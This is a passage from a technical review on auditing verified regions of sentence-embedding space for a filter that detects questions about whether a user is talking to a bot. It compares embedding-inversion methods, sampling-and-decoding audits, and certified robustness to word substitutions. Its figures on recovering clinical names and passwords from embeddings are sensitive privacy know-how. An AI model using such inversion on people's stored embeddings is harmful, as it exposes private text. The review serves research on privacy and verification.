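A single pass recovers none of the Wikipedia passages exactly. Recovering 92 per cent of them requires both the corrections and the search over several guesses, since 50 corrections of a single guess recover fewer than half as many.

The set-ups that recover 92, 61 and 8 per cent of the texts all have an average similarity of 0.99, so high similarity does not show that the text is right. Similarity is still a useful rough guide, because Morris and colleagues found across 1,000 passages that it rises with BLEU and that few outputs have high similarity but low BLEU.

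The corrector recovered 52.0 per cent of the passages after 50 rounds, but only 4.2 per cent when it worked without the embedding of its latest guess. After 20 rounds, the program recovered 51.6 per cent when it started from the first model's guess and 50.0 per cent when it started from random tokens. These results indicate that the target vector determines most of the recovered text and that the starting text hardly matters.

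*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) reproduced these results by running the released models on 1,000 passages per dataset. With GTR-base and the full search, BLEU was 98.5 and 94.0 per cent of passages were recovered exactly. With a single guess and 50 corrections, exact recovery was 59.1 per cent, compared with 40.6 per cent in the original, although BLEU was almost the same (84.6 and 85.4). One wrong comma is enough to make a recovery inexact, so BLEU is probably the more stable measure.

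### Length and subject of the text

Seputis and Langerak could not reproduce the 60.9 per cent recovery rate for ada-002, because Morris and colleagues had not released the model they trained on 32-token texts. The released model for ada-002, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered 4.8 per cent of 32-token passages, with a BLEU of 43.4. On 81-token passages it matched the published figures almost exactly. They also tested both released models on texts of various lengths, and each did best near the length of its training texts.

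Length cannot fully explain the poor results at 32 tokens, though, because the same 128-token model reached a BLEU of 95.1 on Quora questions, which average under 16 tokens. Seputis and Langerak have no clear explanation. The 32-token passages may be harder because they break off mid-sentence, which a model trained mostly on whole passages would rarely have seen, whereas the Quora questions are complete. If so, the questions users ask a chatbot should be among the easier texts to recover.

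Longer texts from other fields are reconstructed poorly. Morris and colleagues got BLEU scores between 14.5 and 25.8 on the eleven collections whose texts averaged more than 100 tokens. Seputis and Langerak often got lower scores, for example 8.6 instead of 22.8 on biomedical questions and answers. They suspect that the original figures came from other versions of the model and, in some cases, from as few as 90 samples.

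Subject matter affects how accurately text is recovered, even when length is fixed. On clinical notes cut to 32 tokens and embedded with GTR-base, vec2text recovered 26.0 per cent exactly. It restored 89.2 per cent of patients' and staff members' full names, but did worst on specialist terms such as "hypoxic". Those errors would hardly matter to an auditor checking only whether a decoded query is medical, but they would matter for the narrower dataset that Casadio and colleagues propose, where the name of the condition decides whether a query is serious.

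Deliberate misspellings are another kind of unusual text, and verified regions contain many of them. None of the inversion tests covered here used misspelled questions, but Seputis and Langerak tested leaked passwords, which don't follow ordinary spelling. The ada-002 model recovered 36 per cent of the weak passwords and 4 per cent of the strong ones, while the GTR-base model recovered none. An inverter may therefore turn "Are you a ronot?" into a correctly spelled question, so an auditor should not assume a region has no misspellings because the decoded text has none.

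The tests closest to chatbot messages come from Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*. They trained vec2text for two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and again for GTR-base. All test texts had 60 to 80 characters, with 800 texts of each kind. The table gives the share that came back exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

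| Kind of text | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about health | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

These rates are far below 92 per cent, but Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and kept a single guess. They warn against reading their results as a failed replication. Their models had also trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, much longer than the test texts. The high rate for health instructions may come from repeated phrasings, such as questions about symptoms, and is weak evidence about clinical notes.

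The paraphrase results are the most interesting for an auditor. A large language model reworded each general instruction, and the reworded version was harder to recover with all three encoders. One explanation is that the inverter is biased towards common phrasings, because it learned which texts are likely as well as which text each vector encodes. If so, decoded text would under-represent the unusual wordings near a point. Elaasar and Lopes mention this bias as a possible cause, but their test cannot separate it from other causes.

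Wrong reconstructions are often close to the original. On BERTScore, which compares two texts by the similarity of their words in context, every kind of prose scored above 87 out of 100 with every encoder. That is encouraging if the auditor wants the general topic, but less so when the label depends on one noun, since "Are you a doctor?" and "Are you a robot?" have the same structure and share most of their words.

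Elaasar and Lopes trained each model only once and give no margins of error. They also ran no control in which the inverter received a shuffled embedding or none, so it is unclear how much of the output came from the vector and how much from T5's knowledge of English.

### Training and encoder calls

Vec2text needs new models for every encoder, and training them took Elaasar and Lopes 32 to 62 hours per encoder on five GPUs. None of these studies covers Sentence-BERT or S-GPT, the encoders Casadio and colleagues used for their regions. Decoding points from those regions requires training an inverter first or using a method that works without one.

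*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method for recovering text from an embedding. An ordinary language model starts from the prompt "tell me a story" and proposes the 30 likeliest next tokens for each of 30 unfinished texts. The program embeds all 900 extended texts, keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the target, and repeats this for the next token. When the text is complete, the search starts again with a prompt that asks for a sentence similar to the result. A correction model then reads the candidates and predicts the original text. Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model once, on 400 documents and one encoder, and used it unchanged with three other encoders.

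They score the output by word overlap (F1), which is 100 when both texts contain the same words in any order. On 32-token web passages, the method scores between 50 and 60 with all four encoders. Vec2text scores 99 on Wikipedia passages of that length, so skipping the training makes the reconstruction less exact. Passage length has little effect on word overlap, which stays between 48 and 53 from 16 to 128 tokens with the only encoder they tested at different lengths.

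With GTR-base, the correction model raises word overlap from 31.8 to 54.4 but lowers similarity to the target from 0.94 to 0.87, because it works without the target vector. The corrected text reads well, while the uncorrected text is often garbled, as in a reconstructed email that opens "Congratulations St Lucie printing". An auditor who wants to learn what lies near a given point should still prefer the uncorrected text, because it is closer to that point.

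Zhang and colleagues' method needs far fewer encoder calls than vec2text, as they claim, if one counts the 5 million embeddings used to train vec2text and decodes only a few vectors. With their settings, one search over 32 tokens embeds up to 28,800 texts, and decoding a web passage takes ten searches, or about 288,000 texts. At that rate, decoding 18 vectors requires more than 5 million embeddings. Decoding took 90 seconds per vector on one GPU, so 1,000 points would take 25 hours.

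Other methods try to save on training in a different way. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) gives an account of two of them.

ALGEN trains a text generator on the auditor's own encoder, then learns a linear map from the target encoder's space to that encoder's space. Zero2Text uses a language model to write candidate sentences and adjusts a similar map as it goes. These methods all need either access to the target encoder or a set of texts with their embeddings. An auditor normally has the target encoder, though an attacker may have neither.

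Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, decodes embeddings without running the encoder. A model starts with 32 masked positions, fills them all in at once, and refines them over eight passes. The target vector steers the model by scaling and shifting the values in each of its layers. Xiao trained a separate model for each of three encoders, on 2 million texts.

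A post by Xiao gives 81.3 per cent of tokens correct as this method's main result, but according to the later version of the paper, that figure comes from the training data and is not a measure of test performance. The best rate of exact recovery in the paper is 13.1 per cent. Xiao attributes the gap to missing feedback, because the model never checks whether its output maps back to the target.

In one of Xiao's controls, a language model that received no vector wrote highly fluent text but got only 2.1 per cent of the tokens right. An auditor therefore cannot treat fluent output as evidence that the inverter used the vector.

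The practical differences between the methods are as follows. The number of encoder calls is calculated from the published settings.

| Method | Encoders tested | Text length | Training for a new encoder | Encoder calls per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text, Morris and colleagues | GTR-base, ada-002 | up to 128 tokens | two days on four GPUs for the slowest model | up to about 3,200 |
| Vec2text, Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base, text-embedding-3-small, mistral-embed | 60–80 characters | 32–62 hours on five GPUs | up to 6 |
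| Zero-shot search, Zhang and colleagues | Contriever, GTE, GTE-Qwen2, GTR | 16–128 tokens | none | up to about 288,000 |
| Masked diffusion, Xiao | jina-embeddings-v3, Qwen3-Embedding, EmbeddingGemma | 32 tokens | one model, 2 million texts | none |

### Vectors that no sentence produced

All the recovery rates so far are for vectors that an encoder computed from real text, but most points in a verified region were not produced this way. The closest published evidence on decoding such points comes from experiments on defences against inversion, in which researchers added random noise to an embedding before trying to decode it. The noisy vector is almost certainly not the embedding of any sentence.

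Two of these experiments used GTR-base, whose embeddings have 768 numbers and length 1. Noise with a standard deviation of σ in each coordinate moves such a vector by about σ × √768, or 28σ. The word-overlap scores are from the full zero-shot method, and the vec2text scores are from ten corrections:

| Noise per coordinate (σ) | Typical distance moved | Vec2text, BLEU | Zero-shot search, word overlap |
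|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 10.3 | 53.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 32.2 |

The two scores measure different things, so only the trend within each column is meaningful. Vec2text fails once the noise moves the vector by about a quarter of its length. The zero-shot search is unaffected at that level and weakens only when the noise is nearly three times as long as the embedding. Vec2text was trained on exact embeddings and seems to depend on their fine detail, whereas the zero-shot search looks for text whose embedding is closest to the vector it receives.

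Even slight rounding of an embedding makes vec2text reconstruct the text less accurately. Seputis and Langerak stored GTR-base embeddings with 8 bits per number, and the embeddings still worked almost as well for document search. On one collection of arguments, though, the BLEU score of the reconstructed text fell from 59.1 to 19.0.

Points in published regions are probably far enough from the centre for this to matter. In 30 dimensions, a random point in a cube with half-width 0.05, the wider of the two sizes that Casadio and colleagues tested, lies about 0.16 from the centre. If their embeddings have a similar scale to those of GTR-base, this distance falls between the noise level at which vec2text still works well and the level at which it fails. The comparison is rough because the encoders differ and because noise spreads equally over all 768 directions, while the cube extends in only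 30. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on noisy embeddings might make vec2text more robust, but they did not try it.

The noise experiments also test an easier task than the auditor's. Each starts from a known sentence and counts a success when the inverter returns that sentence. A point sampled from a box has no original sentence to return, and even the closest text in the whole language may be some distance from it. The studies cited here do not test inversion on points sampled from a region or on points between the embeddings of two sentences. Neither Xiao nor Elaasar and Lopes tested noisy vectors.

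A trained inverter will produce text for any vector, even one far from the embedding of every sentence. An auditor who decodes sampled points therefore has to embed the output again and check where the new vector lies.

Dimension reduction adds a difficulty that these experiments don't cover. An inverter for Sentence-BERT can't decode a point from a 30-dimensional box until the 354 discarded coordinates are filled in. The obvious way to fill them in, using their average values, produces a vector without the fine detail that vec2text appears to rely on.

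## The case for sampling a region and reading the decoded text

A membership test finds only the wrong sentences that someone thought to try. On the invented plane, "Are you a doctor?" lies inside the verified box around "Are you a robot?", but an auditor who tests only sentences about robotics, the weather and train times will find nothing wrong with the box. The auditor could instead decode a point in the box, such as its lower right corner at (2.6, 2.4). Of the six sentences, "Are you a doctor?" has the embedding closest to that corner, 0.14 away, so a good decoder would return it even though nobody had listed it.

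Decoding also avoids a bias in the published test, where Casadio and colleagues derived the wrong-class sentences from N's own training data. A decoder starts from the region and draws on what it learned from other text, so it can produce sentences unlike any in the dataset. Reading them gives people an idea of what the region contains.

The auditor samples points in the box, maps each one back to a vector of the encoder's full size, and decodes that vector into text. The auditor then embeds the text again to check whether the new embedding lies in the box, and asks people what the text means. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure on other kinds of region, which have no formal proof. Geometry, rather than those experiments, supports the steps that involve the reduced space.

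### Choosing the points

The plainest rule is to draw every coordinate at random between the limits of the box, so that each part of the box is equally likely. In many dimensions this rule picks points far from the centre. Take again the 30-dimensional cube with a half-width of 0.05, centred on the embedding of one sentence. A random coordinate differs from the centre by up to 0.05, and the square of the difference averages 0.05²/3. The squared distance is the sum of 30 such squares, so a typical point lies

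√(30 × 0.05² / 3) ≈ 0.16

from the centre, and almost all points lie between 0.12 and 0.20. The corners are 0.05 × √30 ≈ 0.27 away.

The faces of the cube are 0.05 from the centre, so the largest ball that fits inside has a radius of 0.05. That ball takes up π¹⁵ / (15! × 2³⁰) of the cube's volume, or about 2 parts in 10¹⁴. An auditor would have to draw about 50 trillion random points from the cube to expect one inside the ball. Boxes around word-level variants have nearly the same volume and are probably similar, because a box with unequal sides has a longer diagonal than a cube of the same volume.

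Mixing known embeddings keeps the points closer to real text. If x₀ to x₆ are the embeddings of a seed sentence and its six variants, the auditor draws seven weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1, and takes

x = λ₀x₀ + λ₁x₁ + … + λ₆x₆.

A box is convex, so every mixture lies inside it. The mixtures fill the convex hull of the seven sentence embeddings, which uniform sampling of the box practically never hits. They also cluster near the average of these embeddings. If all sets of weights are equally likely, a typical mixture is only about a third as far from that average as the sentences are. Sampling mixtures can find a wrong sentence that lies between right ones, but it leaves the outer parts of the box untested.

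A Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution fitted to known embeddings reaches somewhat beyond them. Seven sentences are too few to fit one in 30 dimensions, because their embeddings don't vary in at least 24 directions, so the auditor needs more sentences or has to fit each coordinate separately. With separate fits, most draws fall outside the box and have to be discarded. A new value falls between the smallest and largest of seven earlier values from the same distribution with probability 6/8. If the 30 coordinates vary independently, all 30 fall within their ranges in only about one draw in 5,600.

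Corners are the least like text. A 30-dimensional box has 2³⁰ of them, about a billion, and each combines 30 extreme values that no single sentence needs to have. But corners are good places to look for points that N gives the other label, because a linear score takes its lowest value over a box at a corner, as in the box verified by hand. An audit of meaning should mostly decode mixtures and Gaussian draws, which stay close to where the encoder is known to put text.

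### From 30 numbers back to 384

The boxes hold points of 30 numbers, but a decoder for the smaller Sentence-BERT model needs 384. Write a rotated embedding as a pair (x, c), where x contains the 30 coordinates that N receives and c contains the 354 that the reduction discards. The transpose of the rotation matrix V turns the pair back into a vector in the encoder's space:

e = (x, c)Vᵀ.

If the reduction first subtracted the average embedding, the auditor adds it back here. Every choice of c gives a different vector e that reduces to the same point x, so the auditor has to choose one of infinitely many vectors.

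The auditor can copy the discarded coordinates c from the embedding of a known sentence in the region, instead of filling them in with averages, which lose fine detail. This moves the known sentence's embedding in the 30 kept directions only. It preserves the detail but probably also pulls the decoded text towards the known sentence. Repeating this with the discarded coordinates of several sentences reduces that pull.

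If an encoder scales its output to length 1, a sampled point must have length 1 too, and rescaling the point can move it outside the box. Suppose such an encoder returns three numbers and the reduction drops the third. The box runs from 0.5 to 0.7 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second, and the auditor samples (0.6, 0.3). If the third coordinate averages 0.2, filling in that average gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), which has length 0.7. Scaling this vector to length 1 gives (0.86, 0.43, 0.29), whose first two coordinates are both above the box's upper limits.

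The auditor should adjust only the discarded part. In the example, a third coordinate of √(1 − 0.6² − 0.3²) ≈ 0.74 gives a vector of length 1 and leaves the sampled point where it was. In general, c must have length √(1 − |x|²), so the auditor can take the discarded coordinates of a known sentence and scale them to that length. If x alone is longer than 1, no vector fits, and the auditor knows for certain that no sentence embeds there. (With a subtracted average, the same calculation applies after adding it back.)

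With a decoder that works by search, the auditor doesn't need to fill in the discarded coordinates or restore the length. The zero-shot method of Zhang and colleagues, for example, could reduce the embedding of each candidate text to 30 numbers and compare those with x. Zhang and colleagues ran their search only on full embeddings, so its accuracy with 30 coordinates is unknown. More texts will match a shorter vector equally well, which is a drawback for recovering one original text but not for finding out which texts fit.

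### The round trip

Let t be the decoded text. The auditor embeds it, reduces the embedding and checks whether P(E(t)) lies in S. The new embedding need not be close to the sampled point, because any text in the box bears on what the box contains. The following table applies the check to the invented plane, with an imperfect decoder:

| Sampled point | Decoded text | New embedding | In the box? | Asks about identity? | Result |
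|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 2.9) | Are you a robot? | (2.0, 3.0) | yes | yes | a right sentence inside |
| (2.6, 2.4) | Are you a doctor? | (2.5, 2.5) | yes | no | false inclusion |
| (2.5, 3.3) | Am I talking to a real person or just a chatbot? | (3.4, 3.1) | no | yes | false exclusion |
| (1.8, 3.4) | Do you know about robotics? | (3.0, 0.8) | no | no | inconclusive |

"Are you a doctor?" proves a false inclusion however unreliable the decoder is, because anyone can embed the sentence and check whether it falls in the box, without using the decoder. Only the sentence's meaning is open to dispute. A decoder that fails 99 times in 100 takes longer to find a counterexample, but that counterexample is as good as one from a perfect decoder.

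If a decoded text re-embeds outside the box, we can't tell whether no sentence embeds near the sampled point or the decoder missed one that does. On the plane, we can tell that the decoder failed on (1.8, 3.4), because "Are you a robot?" lies 0.45 away from that point and the decoded sentence lies 2.9 away. In a real language, nobody has a full list of sentences to check. The question about a real person or a chatbot is still useful, because it has the right meaning and lies outside the box.

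Known sentences can serve as a control. The auditor takes held-out paraphrases that embed inside the box, reduces their embeddings to 30 numbers, fills in the discarded coordinates by the rule used for the sampled points, and decodes them. Suppose 90 of 100 paraphrases decode to text that embeds inside the box, but only 5 of 100 sampled points do. Since the decoder works on real sentences in this region, its failures on the sampled points suggest that most of those points correspond to no text, although they may also be too unlike real embeddings for the decoder to handle. If only 10 of the 100 paraphrases decode to text inside the box, the failures on the sampled points are very weak evidence that those points correspond to no text.

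People, or a separate model that people have checked, have to judge what the decoded texts mean, because N gives every text in a verified region the same label. They need a written rule for doubtful cases and preferably should not be told which texts came from the region. Garbled output needs its own rule. If scrambled questions count as negative, as they do in the robot-identity data, garbled text decoded from inside the box is a false inclusion, though not one that matters much to users.

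Sampling and decoding points takes far longer than a membership test. Marabou verified about 744 of the identity boxes with the best network, and decoding ten points from each would take about eight days on one GPU at the 90 seconds per vector that Zhang and colleagues report. The share of wrong texts among the decoded ones is also not the filter's error rate, because real messages aren't distributed like the sampled points.

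### Evidence from other kinds of region

Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Label Forensics*, come closest to the auditor's task. They try to find out what the labels of an undocumented text classifier mean when the classifier returns only a label. For each label they collect sentences that receive it, most of them written by a language model around words from the dictionary database WordNet. They encode each sentence with T5, add Gaussian noise and decode the result into a new sentence. For each original sentence, a search finds the largest amount of noise at which a set share of the decoded texts, for example 70 per cent, still gets the original label.

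The sentences chosen for a label, each with its own radius, together define a region. Du and colleagues sampled 100 points per label, decoded them and gave the texts to the classifier. Label consistency, the share of texts that received the expected label, was 91.1 per cent for emotions, 86.6 for sentiment, 96.0 for spam, 92.0 for jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules) and 95.5 for toxic language. The average was 92.24 per cent, and individual labels ranged from 82 to 100 per cent.

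These figures show that one can sample points around known sentences and decode them into text that a classifier treats consistently, but they are weaker evidence about what the text means. Du and colleagues choose each radius so that most decoded texts keep their label, which accounts for part of the high score. They do not re-embed the decoded texts or ask people whether each one fits its label. Their T5 model also keeps a vector for every token, which makes decoding much easier than from a single sentence vector.

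In a verified region, label consistency would instead give a minimum for the share of decoded texts that land outside the region. The proof guarantees that any decoded text landing inside gets the verified label, so a text that gets another label must have landed outside. An auditor who found a consistency of 92 per cent would know that at least 8 per cent of the texts had landed outside, but would know nothing about the meaning of those that landed inside.

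Reading the texts helped in one case. Du and colleagues took a two-label classifier with no description from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The sentences they generated for label 0 were critical, such as one about a company policy that is "quite nasty to employees", and those for label 1 were approving. They concluded that the classifier measures sentiment. Short summaries were less dependable. A language model asked to name the shared meaning of each label's sentences proposed "brightness, cleanliness" for the spam filter's legitimate messages and "fulfillment, prerequisites" for jailbreak prompts. An auditor should read the decoded sentences, not only a summary.

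Sampling can test for missing meanings as well as unwanted ones. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) study regions in a language model's activation space, the space of vectors the model computes at one of its layers. Each region is supposed to represent a concept such as animals, countries or days of the week. They sample points from a region, blend each point into the model's activations while the model answers an unrelated instruction, and read the answer. Exclusivity measures whether the answers stay within the concept, which corresponds to having no false inclusions. Completeness measures whether they cover the whole concept, for instance birds and reptiles as well as mammals, which corresponds to having no false exclusions.

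They used 30 sampled points for each of five test instructions. A language model judged whether each answer clearly expressed the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. It also listed the animals, countries and so on that the answers mentioned, and Appapogu and colleagues scored how evenly these were spread, again from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over six concepts for the smallest of their four models, Gemma-3-1B:

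| How the points were chosen | Exclusivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Around the concept's average, along directions fitted by factor analysis | 1.64 | 1.52 |
| Around the concept's average, in all directions | 1.12 | 1.53 |
| Along a single direction, without the average | 0.63 | 1.42 |
| No sampling, the prompt asks for the concept | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Sampling in all directions lowered exclusivity by a third and left completeness unchanged, and it did much worse still on the larger models. This supports using mixtures or fitted Gaussians rather than uniform draws from a cube, which also extend equally in every direction. The comparison is only an analogy, because the regions and the decoding differ, and for each method Appapogu and colleagues report the number of dimensions that scored best.

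Their results also support the main argument for sampling. They built each region from an incomplete list, leaving out whole categories or individual examples, and counted how often the answers included something missing from the list. With factor analysis on Gemma-3-1B, the average counts were 72 for animals, 62 for plants, 76 for vehicles and 26 for countries. Sampled points can evidently lead to members of a class that were not on the list.

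An answer outside the concept is as ambiguous as a failed round trip. The point may lie where the model represents something else, or the model may have followed its instruction and ignored the point, since each blend keeps part of the original activation. Appapogu and colleagues do not map the answers back into the region, so their scores do not distinguish these cases. The scores also depend on the sampling width, which they had to choose because a flat subspace has no edges. A box has edges, so an auditor who samples it uniformly does not have to choose a width, but one who fits a Gaussian does.

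In *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026) build a model that generates text by removing noise from vectors, called latents, and decoding the result. To test how smooth the latent space is, they decode points on the line between the latents of two real texts and measure the perplexity of the output, which is high when a language model assigns the text low probability. The decoded text was more fluent when they trained the decoder to reconstruct GPT-2's internal vectors than when they trained it to predict the exact words.

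Adding noise to the decoder's input during training also helped, up to a point. Raising the noise level from 0.1 to 3 lowered the perplexity of the whole system's generated text from 702 to 66, compared with 26 for real text. This is consistent with Morris and colleagues' suggestion that training on noisy embeddings might make vec2text more robust. But Meshchaninov and colleagues trained the encoder at the same time, so the noise changed the embedding space as well as the decoder. An auditor can't change the encoder, because the proof concerns a classifier trained on its embeddings.

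At a noise level of 4, the system started to repeat itself, which lowered perplexity further, to 38, while a measure of similarity to real text dropped from 89 to 0.4 out of 100. As in Xiao's control, fluent text is poor evidence that the decoding worked. Meshchaninov and colleagues scored the texts decoded from points between two latents only for fluency, so we don't know whether the meaning of those texts also lay between the two originals or whether they would map back to the same part of the space.

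### Whether points without sentences matter

For finding errors that users can experience, most of this effort is wasted, because points that no sentence embeds to never affect a user. A failed round trip is also no evidence against a region in this case. However, an auditor can rarely show that a given point is empty, since another search may find a text that embeds there.

Unoccupied points can still prevent a proof, because a sound verifier cannot prove the region if even one point in it gets a different label. In the same cube of half-width 0.05, suppose that the score for "identity" minus the score for "other" is 0.2 at the centre and falls by 1 per unit of distance towards one corner. At that corner, 0.27 away, the difference is −0.07, so N gives the label "other" and the cube cannot be proved. Yet the difference at a random point is typically only 0.03 from its value at the centre,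 and fewer than one random point in 10 billion gets the label "other". A sampling audit would almost certainly miss the problem, and probably no user would ever encounter it.

Marabou proved far fewer of the cubes than of the word-level boxes, perhaps partly because the cubes extend equally in all 30 directions, including those in which variants of a sentence hardly differ.

Some stray points are occupied by variants of an unwanted sentence, and these variants can make a shrunken box impossible to verify. They can stay inside because Casadio and colleagues shrink the box by moving only one side, just past the unwanted sentence. The researchers suggest looking for better shrinking methods.

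Decoding can help explain why a verifier rejected a region. The verifier often returns a counterexample, a point in the box that the classifier N gives the other label. The auditor can decode that point into text and embed the text again. The text may land in the box and still get the other label from N. In that case, if people agree with N, the box includes a sentence it shouldn't and needs a new shape. If people disagree with N, the classifier has mislabeled a real sentence and needs more training. If no decoded text lands nearby, the proof may have failed because of a point that no user's text can reach, and splitting the box into smaller ones around its known sentences may preserve most of the guarantee.

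Retraining N without changing the box can also produce a proof, but it may make N less accurate on real sentences. Training on the worst point in each box pushes N to label that point "identity" whether or not any sentence embeds there. This may explain part of N's loss of precision after training on the identity boxes, but the experiment does not show how much.

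## The case for certifying listed sentences or text distributions instead

Membership tests and decoding both try to find out what a region contains after someone has drawn it, which is necessary only because the region is a set of vectors. Someone can instead start from text by writing down the sentences that the system must label "identity", or a rule that generates them, and proving that the system labels all of them correctly. The guarantee then covers "Are you a doctor?" only if that sentence is listed or the rule generates it, and a lawyer can read the list to see what is covered.

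When nobody can list the texts, a guarantee can apply to a probability distribution over texts instead, for example that a filter catches at least 90 per cent of messages of a certain kind. A guarantee for a list or a distribution covers less than a verified region seems to, but its holder can say what it covers.

### Lists built by swapping words

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave such a guarantee for classifiers that decide whether a film review is positive or negative. For each word xᵢ of a text x they fix a set S(x, i) of allowed words, which includes xᵢ itself. The others are at most eight near neighbours of xᵢ in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart, minus any that would make the text much less likely according to a language model. A review passes if the following holds:

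for every text x̃ with x̃ᵢ in S(x, i) at every position i, the classifier gives x̃ the correct label.

Multiplying the number of choices for each word gives the length of the list. If "Are you a robot?" allows two spellings of "are", two of "you" and four nouns, the list has 16 sentences. The reviews had a median of 10³¹ variants, far too many to run through a classifier.

Jia and colleagues therefore draw a small box around the vectors of the allowed words at each position. They then compute lower and upper limits for every unit of the network, using each layer's limits to compute the next layer's. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 3, its value is between −1 and 4. The proof succeeds if the final limits rule out every label except the correct one. Training the network on the worst case within these limits keeps them tight.

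The list defines the guarantee here, and the box only has to contain the listed words, whereas in the pipeline of Casadio and colleagues the box defines the guarantee, so its meaning depends on which sentences fall inside. Empty space in the box can make a proof fail, but it doesn't change what the guarantee means. If an unlisted word's vector falls in the box, the word gets the same label too. The guarantee doesn't cover that word, but the classifier may still be wrong about it. The proof also covers every step from the words to the label, because these networks are small and start from a table of word vectors instead of a large encoder that the proof would leave out.

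The best network was provably correct on every variant of 74.2 per cent of 1,000 test reviews. It remained correct on 75.0 per cent after a search for damaging variants, so the proof missed very few reviews on which the network was correct for every variant. The same kind of network with ordinary training remained correct on only 7.9 per cent after the search. However, the best network was less accurate on unaltered reviews, at 81 per cent compared with 89 per cent for ordinary training.

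Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limit the number of changes instead. Their guarantee covers every sentence that differs from the original by at most δ synonyms or typing errors. A box would be too generous, because it would also contain sentences in which every word has changed. Let x₀ be the vector of the original sentence and p₁, p₂, p₃ those of three sentences with one change each, at different places. The sentence with all three changes has the vector

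x₀ + (p₁ − x₀) + (p₂ − x₀) + (p₃ − x₀),

which is the average of the three stretched points x₀ + 3(pₘ − x₀). The convex hull of x₀ and all such stretched points therefore contains every sentence with up to three changes, and Huang and colleagues compute their limits from that shape.

They also ran the classifier on every listed variant, which gives the exact answer. The table shows the share of film-review sentences that the classifier labels correctly when up to three characters may turn into neighbours on the keyboard:

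| Training | Unaltered sentence | Worst variant found by a search | Every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With randomly altered sentences | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| With the worst variants found by a search | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With limits on the worst case | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The third network looked sound until Huang and colleagues checked every variant. They found that the search had missed a typo that changed the label, such as "sern" for "seen", in about half of the test sentences.

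Full enumeration is another alternative to verification. The longest list for three typing errors had 1,436,026 sentences, and the longest for three synonyms had 5,136. Morris and colleagues embedded 5 million passages to train one inverter, so an auditor could embed lists of this size and run N on each embedding. This would check the encoder and the classifier together, without a verifier or a region.

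A verifier is worth using only when a list has too many sentences to run through the model, and nobody can read a list that long. Saying that every covered sentence is known by construction therefore means only that someone knows the rule that generates the list, and that rule can be wrong. For example, Jia and colleagues considered treating a word, its neighbours, their neighbours and so on as one word. In a vocabulary of 50,000, this put 19,122 words into a single class that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so they allow only one step from the original word. Replacing many words in one review could still change its meaning. The evidence against this is that people judged texts altered by an earlier attack with similar lists to have kept their labels, but they judged only a sample of the list.

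The more obvious objection is that users will write sentences that are not on any list. Neither method allows for inserted or deleted words, and Huang and colleagues exclude paraphrases from their guarantee. For example, no series of word swaps turns "Are you a robot?" into "Am I talking to a real person or just a chatbot?"

One reply is that the second question should be its own seed, and that the R-U-A-Robot dataset already supplies many wordings. A wording missing from the list is left uncertified, which is safer than certifying it falsely. There is little evidence that regions cover wordings nobody has written yet, which is their intended advantage over a list. In the test by Casadio and colleagues, few identity variants appeared to lie in verified boxes drawn around other seed sentences. If that is typical, the advantage is small, and it is uncertain what else the regions contain.

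### Majority votes over altered texts

Bounds computed layer by layer become too loose in large models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead makes random changes to the text, which requires only query access to the model. It first uses a language model to reduce the input to its most important words. It then hides a random selection of those words, fills the gaps with similar ones, and records the model's label for the altered text. After 1,000 repetitions, it keeps the largest cluster of altered texts with similar meaning and takes a majority vote of their labels. The guarantee applies to the result of this vote and is expressed as a radius, the number of words that anyone can replace without changing that result.

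The argument rests on how often the random selection hides the replaced words. Suppose two sentences of n words differ in d places and each round keeps s words. If none of the kept words is among the d, both sentences look the same after hiding, so the model gives the same answer. The vote shares can therefore differ by at most

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With ten words, three kept and one replaced, 84 of the 120 choices hide the replaced word, so Δ is 0.30. If "identity" had 90 per cent of the votes, it keeps at least 60 per cent and still wins. With two words replaced, Δ is 0.53 and the guarantee fails, so the radius is 1.

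With ChatGPT-3.5 as the model and 2,000 examples from each dataset, the average radius was 1.58 words for the sentiment of film-review sentences, 3.51 for the topic of news articles and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. The corresponding averages were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 when words were hidden and the gaps were not filled.

These neighbourhoods consist of text, but they still contain sentences that don't belong in them. The formula counts replaced words, whatever they mean, so a radius of 1 around "Are you a robot?" includes "Are you a doctor?". In a mathematical problem, the replaced word can be a number, and a system that still gives the same answer is probably wrong. The guarantee makes more sense for news articles, where replacing three or four words seldom changes the topic.

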